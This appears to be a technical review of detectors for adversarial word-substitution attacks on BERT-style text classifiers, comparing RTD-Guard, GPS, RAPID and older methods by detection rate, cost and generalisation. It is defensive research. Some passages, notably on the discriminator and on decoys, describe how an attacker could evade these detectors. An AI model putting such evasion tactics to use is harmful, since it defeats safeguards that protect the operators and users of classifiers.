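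One of the paper's examples is a news item about a "phishing" e-mail sent to the head of a police fraud squad. The classifier labeled it science and technology with 97% confidence. The attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label became world news with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard blanked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" in the headline. The classifier then labeled the item science and technology again, with 96% confidence. Confidence in world news therefore fell from 54% to at most 4%, a drop of at least 0.50, so the score is at least $0.50^2 = 0.25$.

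RTD-Guard can defeat an attack without finding every altered word. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, the attack changed eleven words, turning "medal" into "decorating" and "Wednesday" into "Domingos". RTD-Guard's five blanks covered fewer than half of the changes, but the classifier's confidence in the correct label, sport, returned to 98%. McDermott and colleagues similarly found that three replacements were enough to reverse most attacks on long reviews.

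The classifier has to process the original text anyway, so detection adds one query and one run of the discriminator. The defender needs the classifier's confidence scores, because $S$ cannot be computed from a label alone, but does not need access to its internal states. If a rented classifier does not recognise BERT's marker for a blank, the defender can delete the five tokens instead. On AG News, with the threshold set to flag 10% of clean texts, deletion caught between 96.2% and 97.6% of attacked texts, depending on the attack, compared with 97.5% to 100% for blanks.

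### Five older detectors

The simplest alternative is to measure how improbable a text is as a whole. Perplexity does this with a language model, here GPT-2, that predicts each word from the ones before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

A high value means that the words surprised the model on average, and the detector flags texts above a threshold.

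Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with less common ones. On IMDb movie reviews, the substitutes chosen by PWWS were typically about a twelfth as frequent as the originals. The researchers' method, FGWS, replaces each rare word with its most frequent synonym and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its first label drops too far. For example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labelled negative. FGWS changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet", and confidence in the positive label returned to 99.9%.

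RDE, described in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022), uses the classifier's internal state rather than the words. For every training text, it takes the last vector that the classifier computes before choosing a label and compresses it from 768 numbers to 100. It then sets aside the outliers and fits a multidimensional bell curve to the vectors of each label. A new text is suspicious if its vector has a low probability under the curve for its predicted label. RDE needs no attack examples, but the defender must be able to read the classifier's vectors.

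WDR removes each word in turn and records how far the predicted label still leads its nearest rival. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, give the example of a hostile review in which an attack changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke". The classifier labelled the altered review positive. Removing "tough" made it negative again and turned a lead of 4.02 into a deficit of 3.64. In the original review, removing even "worst" left the negative label ahead by 3.43. A second model learns to recognise such patterns from clean and attacked texts, so WDR needs labelled attacks. (How well trained detectors transfer to new attacks is the subject of the section on GPS.)

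*GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) is the method most similar to RTD-Guard. It also masks a few suspicious tokens and computes the squared change in confidence. But it selects the tokens with the largest gradients, so the defender needs full access to the classifier.

### How many attacks each detector caught

Zhu and colleagues used a collection of attacked texts that Yoo and colleagues released in 2022. The target was BERT, and the data sets were AG News, IMDb and Yelp. All four attacks substitute words. They are TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj (a version of TextFooler with a stricter similarity requirement). The table gives each detector's true positive rate when its threshold is set to flag 10% of clean texts. The section on RAPID calculates what that rate of false alarms means for a stream of clean and attacked texts.

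| Detector | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BAE | IMDb, PWWS | IMDb, TF-adj | Yelp, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5% | 23.0% | 33.3% | 24.6% | 17.8% |
| FGWS | 82.4% | 65.0% | 88.2% | 72.6% | 62.4% |
| RDE | 95.8% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| GradMask | 95.4% | 90.6% | 91.3% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| WDR | 96.5% | 91.4% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.3% | 98.9% |

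RTD-Guard had the best result, or tied for it, in 11 of the 12 combinations of data set and attack. The exception was TF-adj on IMDb, where RDE and WDR did better. RTD-Guard often led WDR and GradMask by only a point or two, but it doesn't need attack examples, as WDR does, or access to gradients, as GradMask does.

Perplexity did badly whenever the substitutes were fluent. It caught 17.8% of the BAE attacks on Yelp, while flagging texts at random would catch 10% at this setting. One reason is that BAE chooses words to which a language model assigns high probability. Another is that perplexity is an average over the whole text. If an attacker replaces one word with another that is 150 times less likely under GPT-2, and the other words' probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by about 12% in a news item of 44 words but by only 3% in a review of 161 words. Clean texts differ from one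 another by far more than that, because some subjects and writers are less predictable. The discriminator scores each token separately, so the ordinary words around an odd one are not averaged into its score.

FGWS has trouble with BAE for a related reason, since the words BERT predicts as likely are seldom rare. It is less clear how easily an attacker could exploit this. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues found that attacks became much weaker when limited to substitutes as common as the words they replaced, but Moon and colleagues found that attackers could still succeed using only frequent words.

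The choice of data sets probably makes RTD-Guard look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues left out the collection's SST-2 data set, whose movie reviews have a median length of 16 words. Every detector that Yoo and colleagues tested did worse on SST-2. RDE caught 66.1% of TextFooler attacks there, compared with 95.8% on AG News. GradMask is the most relevant comparison because it uses the same score as RTD-Guard. To catch 95% of BAE attacks on a RoBERTa classifier, it had to flag 8.9% of clean texts on IMDb and 61.7% on SST-2. Five blanks remove about 3% of a typical IMDb review but nearly a third of a typical SST-2 review, so what remains of a clean SST-2 review may not be enough to support any label.

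### Why gradients point to the wrong words

An attacker ranks words by their effect on the correct label. The defender doesn't know the correct label, so it has to calculate gradients for the label the classifier gave. After a successful attack that label is wrong, so the defender and the attacker rank words by their effect on different labels. Zhu and colleagues argue that this mismatch severely weakens detection, but "severely" seems too strong for a method that caught more than 90% of attacks in all 12 combinations.

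Their second argument has better support. In a clean text, the words with the largest gradients often carry the meaning. In "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", a gradient method would probably blank "cold" and "rude", leaving nothing to show that the review is a complaint. The classifier's confidence would fall and the detector would raise a false alarm. The discriminator ranks words by how badly they fit, and in clean text the highest-ranked words are mostly names and connecting words. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of blanks, GradMask's overall performance dropped because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's stayed level or improved.

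This difference matters when an attack has changed many words. A defender using GradMask must either blank too few of them or damage clean texts, and Zhu and colleagues got the best results from GradMask with only one or two blanks.

### Milliseconds and queries

Zhu and colleagues timed the detectors on 2,444 news texts, using one RTX 3090 desktop graphics card. Dividing each detector's total time by the number of texts gives its average time per text.

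| Method | Time per text | Classifier queries for $n$ words |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 3.6 ms | 1 |
| RTD-Guard | 14.4 ms | 2 |
| RDE | 26 ms | 1, reading internal vectors |
| FGWS | 32 ms | 2 |
| Perplexity | 50 ms | None, but one run of GPT-2 |
| GradMask | 69 ms | 2, with gradients for one |
| WDR | 157 ms | $n + 1$ |

RTD-Guard takes 14.4 milliseconds, half for the two queries and half for the discriminator. Classification with detection takes four times as long as classification alone, but the delay is still too short for a person to notice. The attacker's search is far slower. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to create 5,000 attacked IMDb reviews with TF-adj, or about half a minute each.

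WDR's time follows from its query count. At 3.6 milliseconds a query, 157 milliseconds is enough for 43 queries, and the median news item has 44 words. The median Yelp review has 152 words and would need 153 queries, which would take more than half a second even if each query were as fast as on a short news item, while RTD-Guard would still need two queries. The number of queries is $O(n)$ in the length of the text for WDR and $O(1)$ for RTD-Guard, but each query takes longer on a longer text.

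The comparison with GradMask is less reliable. According to Moon and colleagues, GradMask needs about one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so even with the second query GradMask should take around 15 milliseconds, but Zhu and colleagues measured 69. Much of the difference probably comes from the software rather than the method. The same may be true of FGWS, whose two queries account for only 7 of its 32 milliseconds. Better programming might eliminate RTD-Guard's speed advantage over GradMask, though it would not eliminate the advantage over WDR.

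All these times are averages over many texts. If the software processed the texts in batches, a text arriving on its own would take longer than the average. A smaller discriminator would save little time. Replacing the standard 335-million-parameter version with a 14-million-parameter one saves 2.7 milliseconds per text but reduces the true positive rate for BAE on AG News from 98.1% to 90.9%.

### Fewer words to test

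Another way to save time is to keep a slow detector and apply it to fewer words. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces MLMD, a detector that hides each word in turn and has a masked language model suggest three replacements. The classifier labels every resulting text, and MLMD computes the share of labels that differ from the original one. An attacked text should lose its label more often than a clean text, which should keep it through nearly all of these changes. A text of $n$ words needs $n$ runs of the masked language model and $3n$ classifier queries, or 172 runs in all for a 43-word news item.

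In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first found that, in hindsight, at least 70% of the words in a text could be left out with little effect on detection. Their detector, GradMLMD, uses one forward and one backward pass to rank the words by gradient and tests only the top 30%. For the same news item, this reduces the 172 runs to 52, plus the gradient calculation. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. On AG News with BERT as the target, F1 for TextFooler attacks fell from 0.985 to 0.981. The loss was noticeable in 5 of the 48 settings they tried.

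GradMLMD's success complicates the case against gradients. The words with the smallest gradients overlapped by 86% on average with the words that proved unimportant. So gradients seem good at ruling words out, even if they are worse at identifying the altered ones. GradMLMD also hides only one word at a time and refills the gap, which damages a clean text less than several blanks at once.

Refilling matters much more in GradMLMD than in RTD-Guard. Without it, GradMLMD's F1 score for TextFooler on AG News fell from 0.981 to 0.950. When Zhu and colleagues refilled RTD-Guard's blanks, detection did not improve, and for BAE it dropped from 98.1% to 95.2%. This is probably because GradMLMD hides important words, which have to be restored in a clean text, while RTD-Guard mostly hides words that can be left out of one.

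GradMLMD still needs more runs for longer texts. An IMDb review of 215 words needs 260 runs, and even the 52 runs for a news item would take about 190 milliseconds at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for BERT. It also requires full access to the classifier. However, it has been tested on a second type of attack, misspellings by DeepWordBug, where it scored 0.939 on AG News, compared with 0.903 for GradMask.

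### Attacks outside the test

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only on word substitutions. They left out misspellings because spelling checkers can often filter them, and rewritten sentences because such attacks succeed less often and preserve meaning poorly. The discriminator might well notice a misspelling like "rdue", but a fluent paraphrase is harder to detect because it may contain no word that looks out of place. The discriminator also works only in the language it was trained on, so a service that receives text in several languages would need one for each.

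The threshold of 0.09 comes from validation data. If those data include attacked texts, the defender needs some examples of attacks, though only to set this one number. A defender who has only clean texts could pick a threshold that flags a tolerable share of them. The rates in the comparison use a threshold that flags 10% of clean texts, so they do not measure how a threshold of 0.09 would perform on a new task.

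Detecting an attack does not reveal the input's correct label. In the paper's three worked examples, the classifier labelled the blanked copy correctly, but the evaluation measures only detection, not the accuracy of those labels. Sometimes the operator doesn't need the correct label. Yoo and colleagues point out that a company using reviews to learn what its customers think would do better to discard an attacked review than to correct it, because the attacker is not a customer whose opinion it wants.

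Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the discriminator. Their attacked texts were four years old and designed to fool BERT alone. ELECTRA's discriminator is free to download, so an attacker could run it while searching for substitutes and reject any with a high $p_i$. RTD-Guard would then blank out harmless words and leave the false label in place.

The closest evidence comes from other detectors. Yoo and colleagues had attackers keep altering the text after the classifier's label had changed. RDE became less accurate, while perplexity and FGWS became more accurate, because the stronger attacks changed more words. An attacker with full access to the classifier could evade RDE, but the resulting text had worse grammar and was less similar in meaning to the original. Zhang and colleagues argue that GradMLMD would be hard to evade because the attacker would need text that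 a masked language model scores as normal, but they did not test this.

An attacker might also use decoys against RTD-Guard. In a report on the German chancellor adopting a child, RTD-Guard used two of its five blanks on "#39;", a badly converted apostrophe that was already in the clean text. The other three were enough to restore the label. An attacker who added five or more such oddities might use up all the blanks and leave the altered words untouched. The defender could blank more tokens, which would require no extra queries and did not hurt detection on the long texts in the test, but a 16-word review would leave little room to do so.

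## GPS: a detector trained on one attack and tested on another

RTD-Guard needs no attacked texts for training, because its discriminator learned from ordinary text to detect replaced words. A defender can instead train a detector on examples of known attacks and hope that it also catches others. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, built such a detector to fill what they saw as a gap in "attack-agnostic" detection. They trained it on one attack and tested it on another, which is a good way to check whether it is attack-agnostic.

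### How far a sentence moves when a word disappears

GPS relies on attacked texts lying just past the classifier's decision boundary. Clean texts usually lie further from it because training lowers the classifier's loss on them, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*. Tuck and Verma expected the instability of attacked texts to appear in the classifier's internal vectors as well as in its labels. GPS measures it as follows:

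1. Run the classifier on the text and average the vectors in its last layer into one vector, $e$, which represents the whole sentence (its embedding).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label the classifier gave, and rank the words by the size of their gradients.
3. Replace the highest-ranked word with a blank, compute the new embedding $\tilde{e}_k$, and measure how far it has moved. Put the word back and repeat with the next one, up to 20 words.
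4. Write each tested word's gradient and movement at its place in the text, with zeros for the other words, and pass the two rows of numbers to a small trained network that labels the text clean or perturbed.

The movement in step 3, which Tuck and Verma call sensitivity, is a cosine distance:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e \cdot \tilde{e}_k}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{e}_k \rVert}$$

The sensitivity is zero if the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. In a longer version of the paper, Tuck and Verma (2025) illustrate it with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attack changes "awful" to "terrible". In the attacked sentence, blanking "film" gives a sensitivity of 0.010, blanking "severely" gives 0.012, and blanking "terrible" gives 0.028. In the original sentence, blanking "awful" gives 0.014.

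The network in step 4 is a BiLSTM, which reads a sequence in both directions. It has about 257,000 parameters; RoBERTa has roughly 500 times as many. The target classifier stays unchanged.

### Masking random words

Tuck and Verma used three data sets (AG News, IMDb and Yelp), three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug) and two classifiers (RoBERTa and the somewhat larger DeBERTa). For each of the 18 combinations, they prepared 5,000 texts for training and validation, half of them attacked, and 1,000 for testing. They kept only attacked texts that had fooled the classifier.

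Sensitivity averaged 0.028 for perturbed inputs and 0.014 for clean ones. Cosine distance somewhat exaggerates this difference, since the values correspond to angles of about 14 and 10 degrees. Perturbed inputs were more sensitive in 88.9% of the experiments rather than all of them, which makes it hard to accept Tuck and Verma's description of instability as an "intrinsic property" of such inputs.

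When they masked 20 random words instead of those with the largest gradients, the averages were 0.026 and 0.013, almost the same ratio. The whole text therefore seems to be less stable after an attack, not just the altered words. But detection was less accurate with random words, averaging 77.5% over the 18 combinations, compared with 88.5% for words chosen by gradient.

Part of that advantage may come from the gradient values themselves rather than from masking the right words. In the random version, every tested word gets an importance of 1, so the network receives the sensitivities but no gradients. The gradient of the loss is close to zero when a classifier gives its label a probability near 1, and it tends to grow as that probability falls. The probability is usually lower for a text just past the decision boundary, so the gradients alone can help identify such texts. A fairer comparison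 would mask the words with the largest gradients but withhold the gradient values from the network.

### Three attacks, nine combinations

For the transfer experiment, Tuck and Verma trained GPS on one attack, using Yelp and IMDb reviews, and tested it on each of the three attacks. The table gives F1 scores, with tests on the training attack in bold.

| Trained on | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on BERT-Attack |
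|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | **0.904** | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.875 | **0.943** | 0.649 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.875 | 0.862 | **0.844** |

Comparing F1 scores within a column of the table shows the effect of training on a different attack, because every detector in a column is tested on the same attack. On DeepWordBug's misspellings, a detector trained on TextFooler's word substitutions scores 0.915, which is 2.8 points lower than the 0.943 of a detector trained on DeepWordBug. On BERT-Attack, the TextFooler detector scores 0.839, close to the 0.844 of a detector trained on BERT-Attack. Comparing scores along a row is misleading because some attacks, such as DeepWordBug, are easier to detect than others. The TextFooler detector scores 0.904 on TextFooler itself, so it appears to do better on DeepWordBug and much worse on BERT-Attack.

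Transfer fails when the detector is trained on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and tested on BERT-Attack, which makes fluent substitutions. Its F1 score falls from 0.943 to 0.649, nearly 20 points below that of a detector trained on BERT-Attack. If half the test texts were attacked, a program that flagged everything would score 0.667. The detector may still have learned something, because F1 also falls when a detector that flags few texts misses many attacks. For example, if nine in ten of its flags were correct, a score of 0.649 would mean that it caught about half of the attacks, which would still be a poor result for a defender.

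Tuck and Verma conclude that GPS "generalizes to unseen datasets, attacks, and models without retraining". For attacks, the evidence supports a narrower claim. Performance dropped by between half a point and eight points in five of the six transfers, and the other transfer failed badly. The detector that failed had scored highest of the three on its own training attack, so a defender choosing by that score would have picked it.

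### Why misspellings may be poor training for fluent substitutions

According to Tuck and Verma, DeepWordBug is the weakest attack, and training on a weak attack gives limited protection against a stronger one. Their table only partly supports this explanation. TextFooler is also harder to detect than DeepWordBug, yet a detector trained on DeepWordBug scored 0.875 on it. BERT-Attack is harder to detect than TextFooler, yet a detector trained on TextFooler performed almost as well on BERT-Attack.

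The kinds of words each attack substitutes may provide a better explanation. A classifier like RoBERTa splits a misspelling such as "rdue" into fragments that rarely occur together, so blanking it should move the embedding a long way. BERT-Attack's substitutes fit their context better, so blanking one should move the embedding less. A network trained only on misspellings could learn to rely on large movements and miss small ones. TextFooler's synonyms are often clumsier than BERT-Attack's, so the movements they cause should fall somewhere in between. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the published sensitivities are averages over all three attacks.

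There is better evidence that GPS detects misspellings in a different way. Tuck and Verma scored each word-ranking method on how well it placed the altered words near the top, and compared these scores with detection accuracy. The correlation was 0.655 for BERT-Attack and 0.517 for TextFooler, but −0.103 for DeepWordBug, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On IMDb reviews, masking 20 random words detected DeepWordBug with about 93% accuracy, compared with 74% for BERT-Attack on RoBERTa and 61% on DeBERTa. Twenty words are about a tenth of a typical review, so the misspellings seem to disturb the whole text. A network trained on such texts can detect them largely without learning which individual words matter, but it has to learn this to recognise BERT-Attack.

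None of the three attacks rephrases whole sentences, so GPS has not been tested on that kind of attack. A rephrased sentence may contain no single word whose removal moves the embedding unusually far.

### Rival detectors and other kinds of transfer

Tuck and Verma compared GPS with two detectors from 2023. TextShield trains a network on gradients and related measures of each word's influence. The sharpness detector, by Zheng and colleagues, searches the neighbourhood of a text's word vectors for the point where the classifier's loss is highest. With $x_0$ for the text's vectors and $y^*$ for the label the classifier gave, it approximates

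$$\max_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \leq \epsilon} \ell(x, y^*)$$

and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. The loss should rise steeply around an attacked text and slowly around a clean one. Zheng and colleagues used attacked texts only to choose the threshold and a few settings of the search.

The next table gives F1 scores when the training and test conditions match and when they differ. When the data set or classifier differed, the training data included all three attacks.

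| Change | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, average of six transfers | 0.897 → 0.836 | 0.826 → 0.801 | 0.834 → 0.835 |
| DeepWordBug to BERT-Attack | 0.943 → 0.649 | 0.831 → 0.729 | 0.835 → 0.839 |
| Yelp to IMDb | 0.883 → 0.878 | 0.838 → 0.806 | 0.913 → 0.755 |
| IMDb to Yelp | 0.902 → 0.855 | 0.822 → 0.848 | 0.886 → 0.765 |
| RoBERTa to DeBERTa | 0.886 → 0.827 | 0.835 → 0.822 | 0.835 → 0.758 |
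| DeBERTa to RoBERTa | 0.852 → 0.880 | 0.813 → 0.798 | 0.841 → 0.774 |

TextShield's worst result came from the same transfer as GPS's, although its drop was smaller. This suggests that the problem lies partly in training on misspellings and not only in GPS. (Tuck and Verma had to rebuild TextShield from its description because they found no official code, so its scores are less certain.)

The sharpness detector's scores hardly changed with the attack, because it learns little from attacked texts and so is unlikely to fit one attack too closely. But it lost 7 to 16 points when the data set or classifier changed, probably because a threshold that suits one data set or classifier does not suit another. GPS lost at most six points under the same changes. For a defender facing unknown attacks, a steady score across attacks matters more, because the defender knows which classifier is running and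 can collect clean texts of the right kind, while the attacker chooses the attack. The data set test was also fairly mild, since Yelp and IMDb are both collections of positive and negative reviews.

An average can hide a failure that an attacker would look for. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) therefore defines a detector's generalisability as its worst result:

$$\mathrm{Gen}(D) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} P(D, a)$$

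where $P(D,a)$ is the performance of detector $D$ under attack $a$ and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attacks on text. Over the three attacks here, the sharpness detector's lowest score is 0.829. GPS's is 0.649 if trained on DeepWordBug, 0.839 if trained on TextFooler and 0.844 if trained on BERT-Attack. So a defender who trains GPS on fluent substitutions gets a slightly better worst case than sharpness offers. These minimums cover three attacks, however, and adding more can only leave them the same or lower them.

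### Clean inputs, time and access

Tuck and Verma mostly report accuracy and F1, which do not measure how often GPS flags clean inputs. If GPS were equally accurate on clean and perturbed inputs, its average accuracy of 88.5% would mean that it flagged about 11% of clean texts. The longer version describes a variant of GPS that measures importance by averaging gradients over up to 100 steps. With 100 steps, this variant caught 92% of TextFooler attacks on AG News, but its precision implies that it flagged about 27% of clean texts. Ordinary GPS was more accurate, so it probably flagged a smaller share of clean texts.

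For each input, GPS needs 21 forward passes and one backward pass through the classifier, however many words the text has. Tuck and Verma found that testing five words preserved more than 98% of the performance they obtained with 50. GPS is fast only when it tests a small number of words. In their timing test, it took 28 to 249 seconds, depending on the data and the number of words tested, compared with 51 to 86 seconds for sharpness and 111 to 233 seconds for TextShield.

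The defender needs access to the classifier's gradients and internal vectors. Tuck and Verma suggest taking the gradients from a substitute model if necessary, but step 3 would still need the target classifier's embeddings, so GPS does not suit a rented classifier. The attacks in the experiments also targeted only the classifier, not GPS. An attacker who kept altering the text after the label changed might move it to a more stable region and remove the signal GPS measures.

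### Three meanings of "unknown attack"

Part of the disagreement over what counts as attack-agnostic comes from the word "unknown", which covers three quite different situations.

**The defender has examples of several attacks but does not know which one an attacker will use.** This was true of GPS in the tests that changed the data set or classifier, because its training data covered all three attacks. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for altered images and malware on a mixture of attacks and then tested it on each. They called this "multi-attack robustness" and declined to call it "attack-agnostic".

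**The attack is absent from training.** This was true of GPS's attack-transfer tests and TextShield's main tests. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) left out the attack under test and trained on the other three. All four were word substitutions, and two of them were a genetic algorithm and an improved version of it. Training on one of those two and testing on the other shows little about unfamiliar attacks. TextShield's F1 scores ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% on word substitutions, but were about 85% on a character-level attack and between 76.9% and 81.4% on two sentence-level attacks. Two older detectors in the same comparison, FGWS and WDR, also did worse on sentence-level attacks. Mosca and colleagues had claimed only that WDR generalises across word-level attacks, and these results suggest they were right to limit the claim.

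A test on an unseen attack may still overstate a detector's accuracy if the detector was trained on the same data set. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 data sets to recognise malicious chatbot prompts. With ordinary test splits, a malicious prompt received a higher score than a harmless one 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin held out each data set completely, partly because the classifiers had learned to recognise the data sets themselves. GPS's transfer tests changed the attack, the data set or the classifier, but never the attack and the data set together. A deployed detector may well face both changes at once, as happens with jailbreaks that change over months.

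**The defender has no attack examples.** Zhu and colleagues designed RTD-Guard for this case and listed TextShield among the detectors that need attack examples. A different group, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2021), tried this earlier in *TREATED*. They split the classifier's embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, into several parts that share the remaining layers. Each part serves as a separate reference model, and TREATED flags an input if these models give it different labels.

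Let $p$ be the share of clean inputs on which the reference models agree, and $q$ the share of perturbed inputs on which they agree. The probability that a flagged input is perturbed is then

$$P(\text{perturbed} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{1-q}{(1-p)+(1-q)}$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.1$, this gives about 95%. But the formula assumes that half of all inputs are perturbed, and the result would be much lower if attacks were rare.

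TREATED assumes that an attack will fool some reference models and not others, although the paper describes the defence as working "without making any assumptions" about attacks. This worked for a small convolutional network on IMDb, where TREATED caught 96.2% of DeepWordBug attacks and flagged 5.2% of clean texts. With RoBERTa as the target, it caught only 58.6% of attacks and flagged 16.1% of clean texts. Most of RoBERTa's knowledge of language is in the layers that the reference models share, which may be why an attack often fooled them together.

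## RAPID: repairing only the flagged sentences in a mixed stream

*The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2024) introduced RAPID (short for "reactive perturbation defocusing"), which checks every text and rewrites only the ones it flags. It repairs a flagged text by attacking it a second time, hence the paper's title. Detectors such as RTD-Guard and GPS also flag suspicious texts but don't correct their labels, while Mask-Defense corrects labels but rewrites every text.

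### One model that classifies and detects

Yang and Li build the detector into the target classifier. They first run three word-substitution attacks (BAE, PWWS and TextFooler) on the training texts and keep all the results, including the attempts that failed to change the label. Then they train a single model with the loss

$$L = L_c + L_d + L_a + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

$L_c$ is the classification loss on clean texts only, $L_a$ is the classification loss on perturbed texts, and $L_d$ is the loss for telling the two kinds of text apart. The last term discourages large parameters $\theta$. Keeping $L_a$ separate from $L_c$ is meant to stop adversarial training from harming accuracy on clean text, and it seems to work. On four data sets, the joint model's clean accuracy was never more than 0.4 points below that of an ordinary classifier.

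One pass through the model gives both a label and a flag, so detection adds almost no time. But the defender has to retrain the classifier and attack the training set three times, which Yang and Li acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

Part of the protection comes from adversarial training rather than from detection or repair. Without the adversarial training loss $L_a$, the classifier's accuracy before repair fell from 50.5% to 16.1% on AG News under TextFooler, and detection of BAE attacks on SST-2 fell from 79.0% to 57.0%.

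### Repairing a text by attacking it again

RAPID handles each incoming text as follows:

1. Run the joint model. If it does not flag the text, return the label.
2. If it flags the text, assume that the label is wrong and run PWWS on the text, replacing words with synonyms until the label changes.
3. Produce three rewrites in this way and compare the model's internal vectors for them. Return the label of the rewrite that is most similar to the other two.

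In Yang and Li's example, an attacker changes "the most intriguing exploration of alienation" to "the most intriguing investigation of alienation". RAPID then changes "intriguing" to "interesting", which restores the correct label even though "investigation" remains. Attacked texts usually lie just past the decision boundary, so the smallest change that flips the label tends to restore the correct one.

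The choice of attack for step 2 matters little. On AG News, RAPID repaired 96.5% of the TextFooler attacks it detected when step 2 used TextFooler, and 96.8% when it used PWWS. The comparison in step 3 improves results by up to about four points.

RAPID repaired up to 99.9% of the attacks it detected, but that figure comes from data sets with only two labels, where it means very little. If a review can only be positive or negative and the attack has made the label wrong, any change of label is a correct repair. A program that reversed the label of every detected attack would score 100% without rewriting anything. The results on AG News, which has four topics, and Yahoo, which has ten, are better evidence for the method. RAPID repaired between 92.5% and 96.8% of detected attacks on those data sets.

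### Counting the attacks it misses

End-to-end accuracy also counts missed attacks. The table gives some of the results with BERT as the classifier. The last column is a check, calculated by adding the successful attacks that were both detected and repaired back to the accuracy under attack.

| Data set and attack | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Attacks detected | Detected attacks repaired | Reported accuracy after repair | Calculated accuracy after repair |
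|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 94.3% | 50.5% | 90.3% | 96.8% | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| AG News, BAE | 94.3% | 74.8% | 57.6% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 85.6% |
| Yahoo, TextFooler | 76.5% | 13.6% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 91.7% | 16.2% | 94.0% | 99.9% | 89.7% | 87.1% |
| Amazon reviews, PWWS | 94.2% | 15.6% | 97.3% | 99.99% | 94.4% | 92.1% |

The reported accuracies are too high to be consistent with the other columns. RAPID might have corrected some texts that the classifier got wrong before any attack, but that cannot explain the whole difference. On AG News under BAE, correcting all of those errors would raise accuracy from 85.6% to only 91.3%, still below the reported 93.6%. The published definitions don't explain the discrepancy, so the calculated figures are safer to rely on. They are still good results, though the attacks could not query the whole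 system.

RAPID depends heavily on its detector, which missed more than two in five BAE attacks, even though RAPID's repairs were as good against BAE as against other attacks. BAE's more fluent substitutions are a likelier cause of the weaker detection on AG News than the one Yang and Li give, a lack of news in BERT's training data. That lack can't be the main reason, because the same detector caught about 90% of PWWS and TextFooler attacks on AG News. With DeBERTa as the classifier, detection of BAE attacks rose to 90.2%.

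Yang and Li also tried four attacks that were absent from training. PSO and IGA search for combinations of substitutes, DeepWordBug misspells words, and CLARE makes fluent edits with a masked language model. These are the shares that RAPID detected:

| Unseen attack | AG News | Yahoo | SST-2 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 68.5% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| IGA | 76.7% | 82.7% | 89.3% | 92.3% |
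| DeepWordBug | 72.7% | 72.7% | 95.4% | 87.0% |
| CLARE | 62.8% | 64.9% | 62.5% | 60.4% |

Detection transferred fairly well to most of these attacks but poorly to CLARE, where reported end-to-end accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 65.3%. Some of the other end-to-end figures look impossible. For PSO on AG News, Yang and Li report 90.4%, but a system that detected 68.5% of the attacks could reach at most about 75%, even with perfect repairs.

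On an RTX 3090 graphics card, RAPID took 8 milliseconds or less to process a text it did not flag, and 1.3 seconds to repair a TextFooler attack on AG News. Yang and Li report that repair takes nearly 50% less time than the attack, which took 2.5 seconds in this case. A reduction that large appeared only on AG News. On Yahoo, repairs took 22% to 33% less time than the attacks. On Amazon reviews, a TextFooler attack took 4.0 seconds and its repair took 4.6.

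### An earlier design with gentler repairs

In 2022, Wang and colleagues combined a detector with a repair step. Their general anomaly detector is a separate BERT model trained on clean texts and on four character-, word- and sentence-level attacks. When it flags a text, the system replaces a random 25% of the words with dictionary synonyms and classifies the result. Unflagged texts go to the classifier unchanged. They also train the classifier on randomly altered texts so that it can handle them.

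They chose random synonyms after a comparison on SST-2. On finished TextFooler attacks, translating the text into another language and back raised accuracy from 36.2% to 76.6%, while random synonyms raised it to only 59.6%. But when the attack could query the defended classifier during its search, accuracy was 36.0% with back-translation and 74.5% with random synonyms. The attack could find text that still fooled the classifier after passing through a fixed translation system, but randomly changing synonyms made the classifier's scores an unreliable guide for the search.

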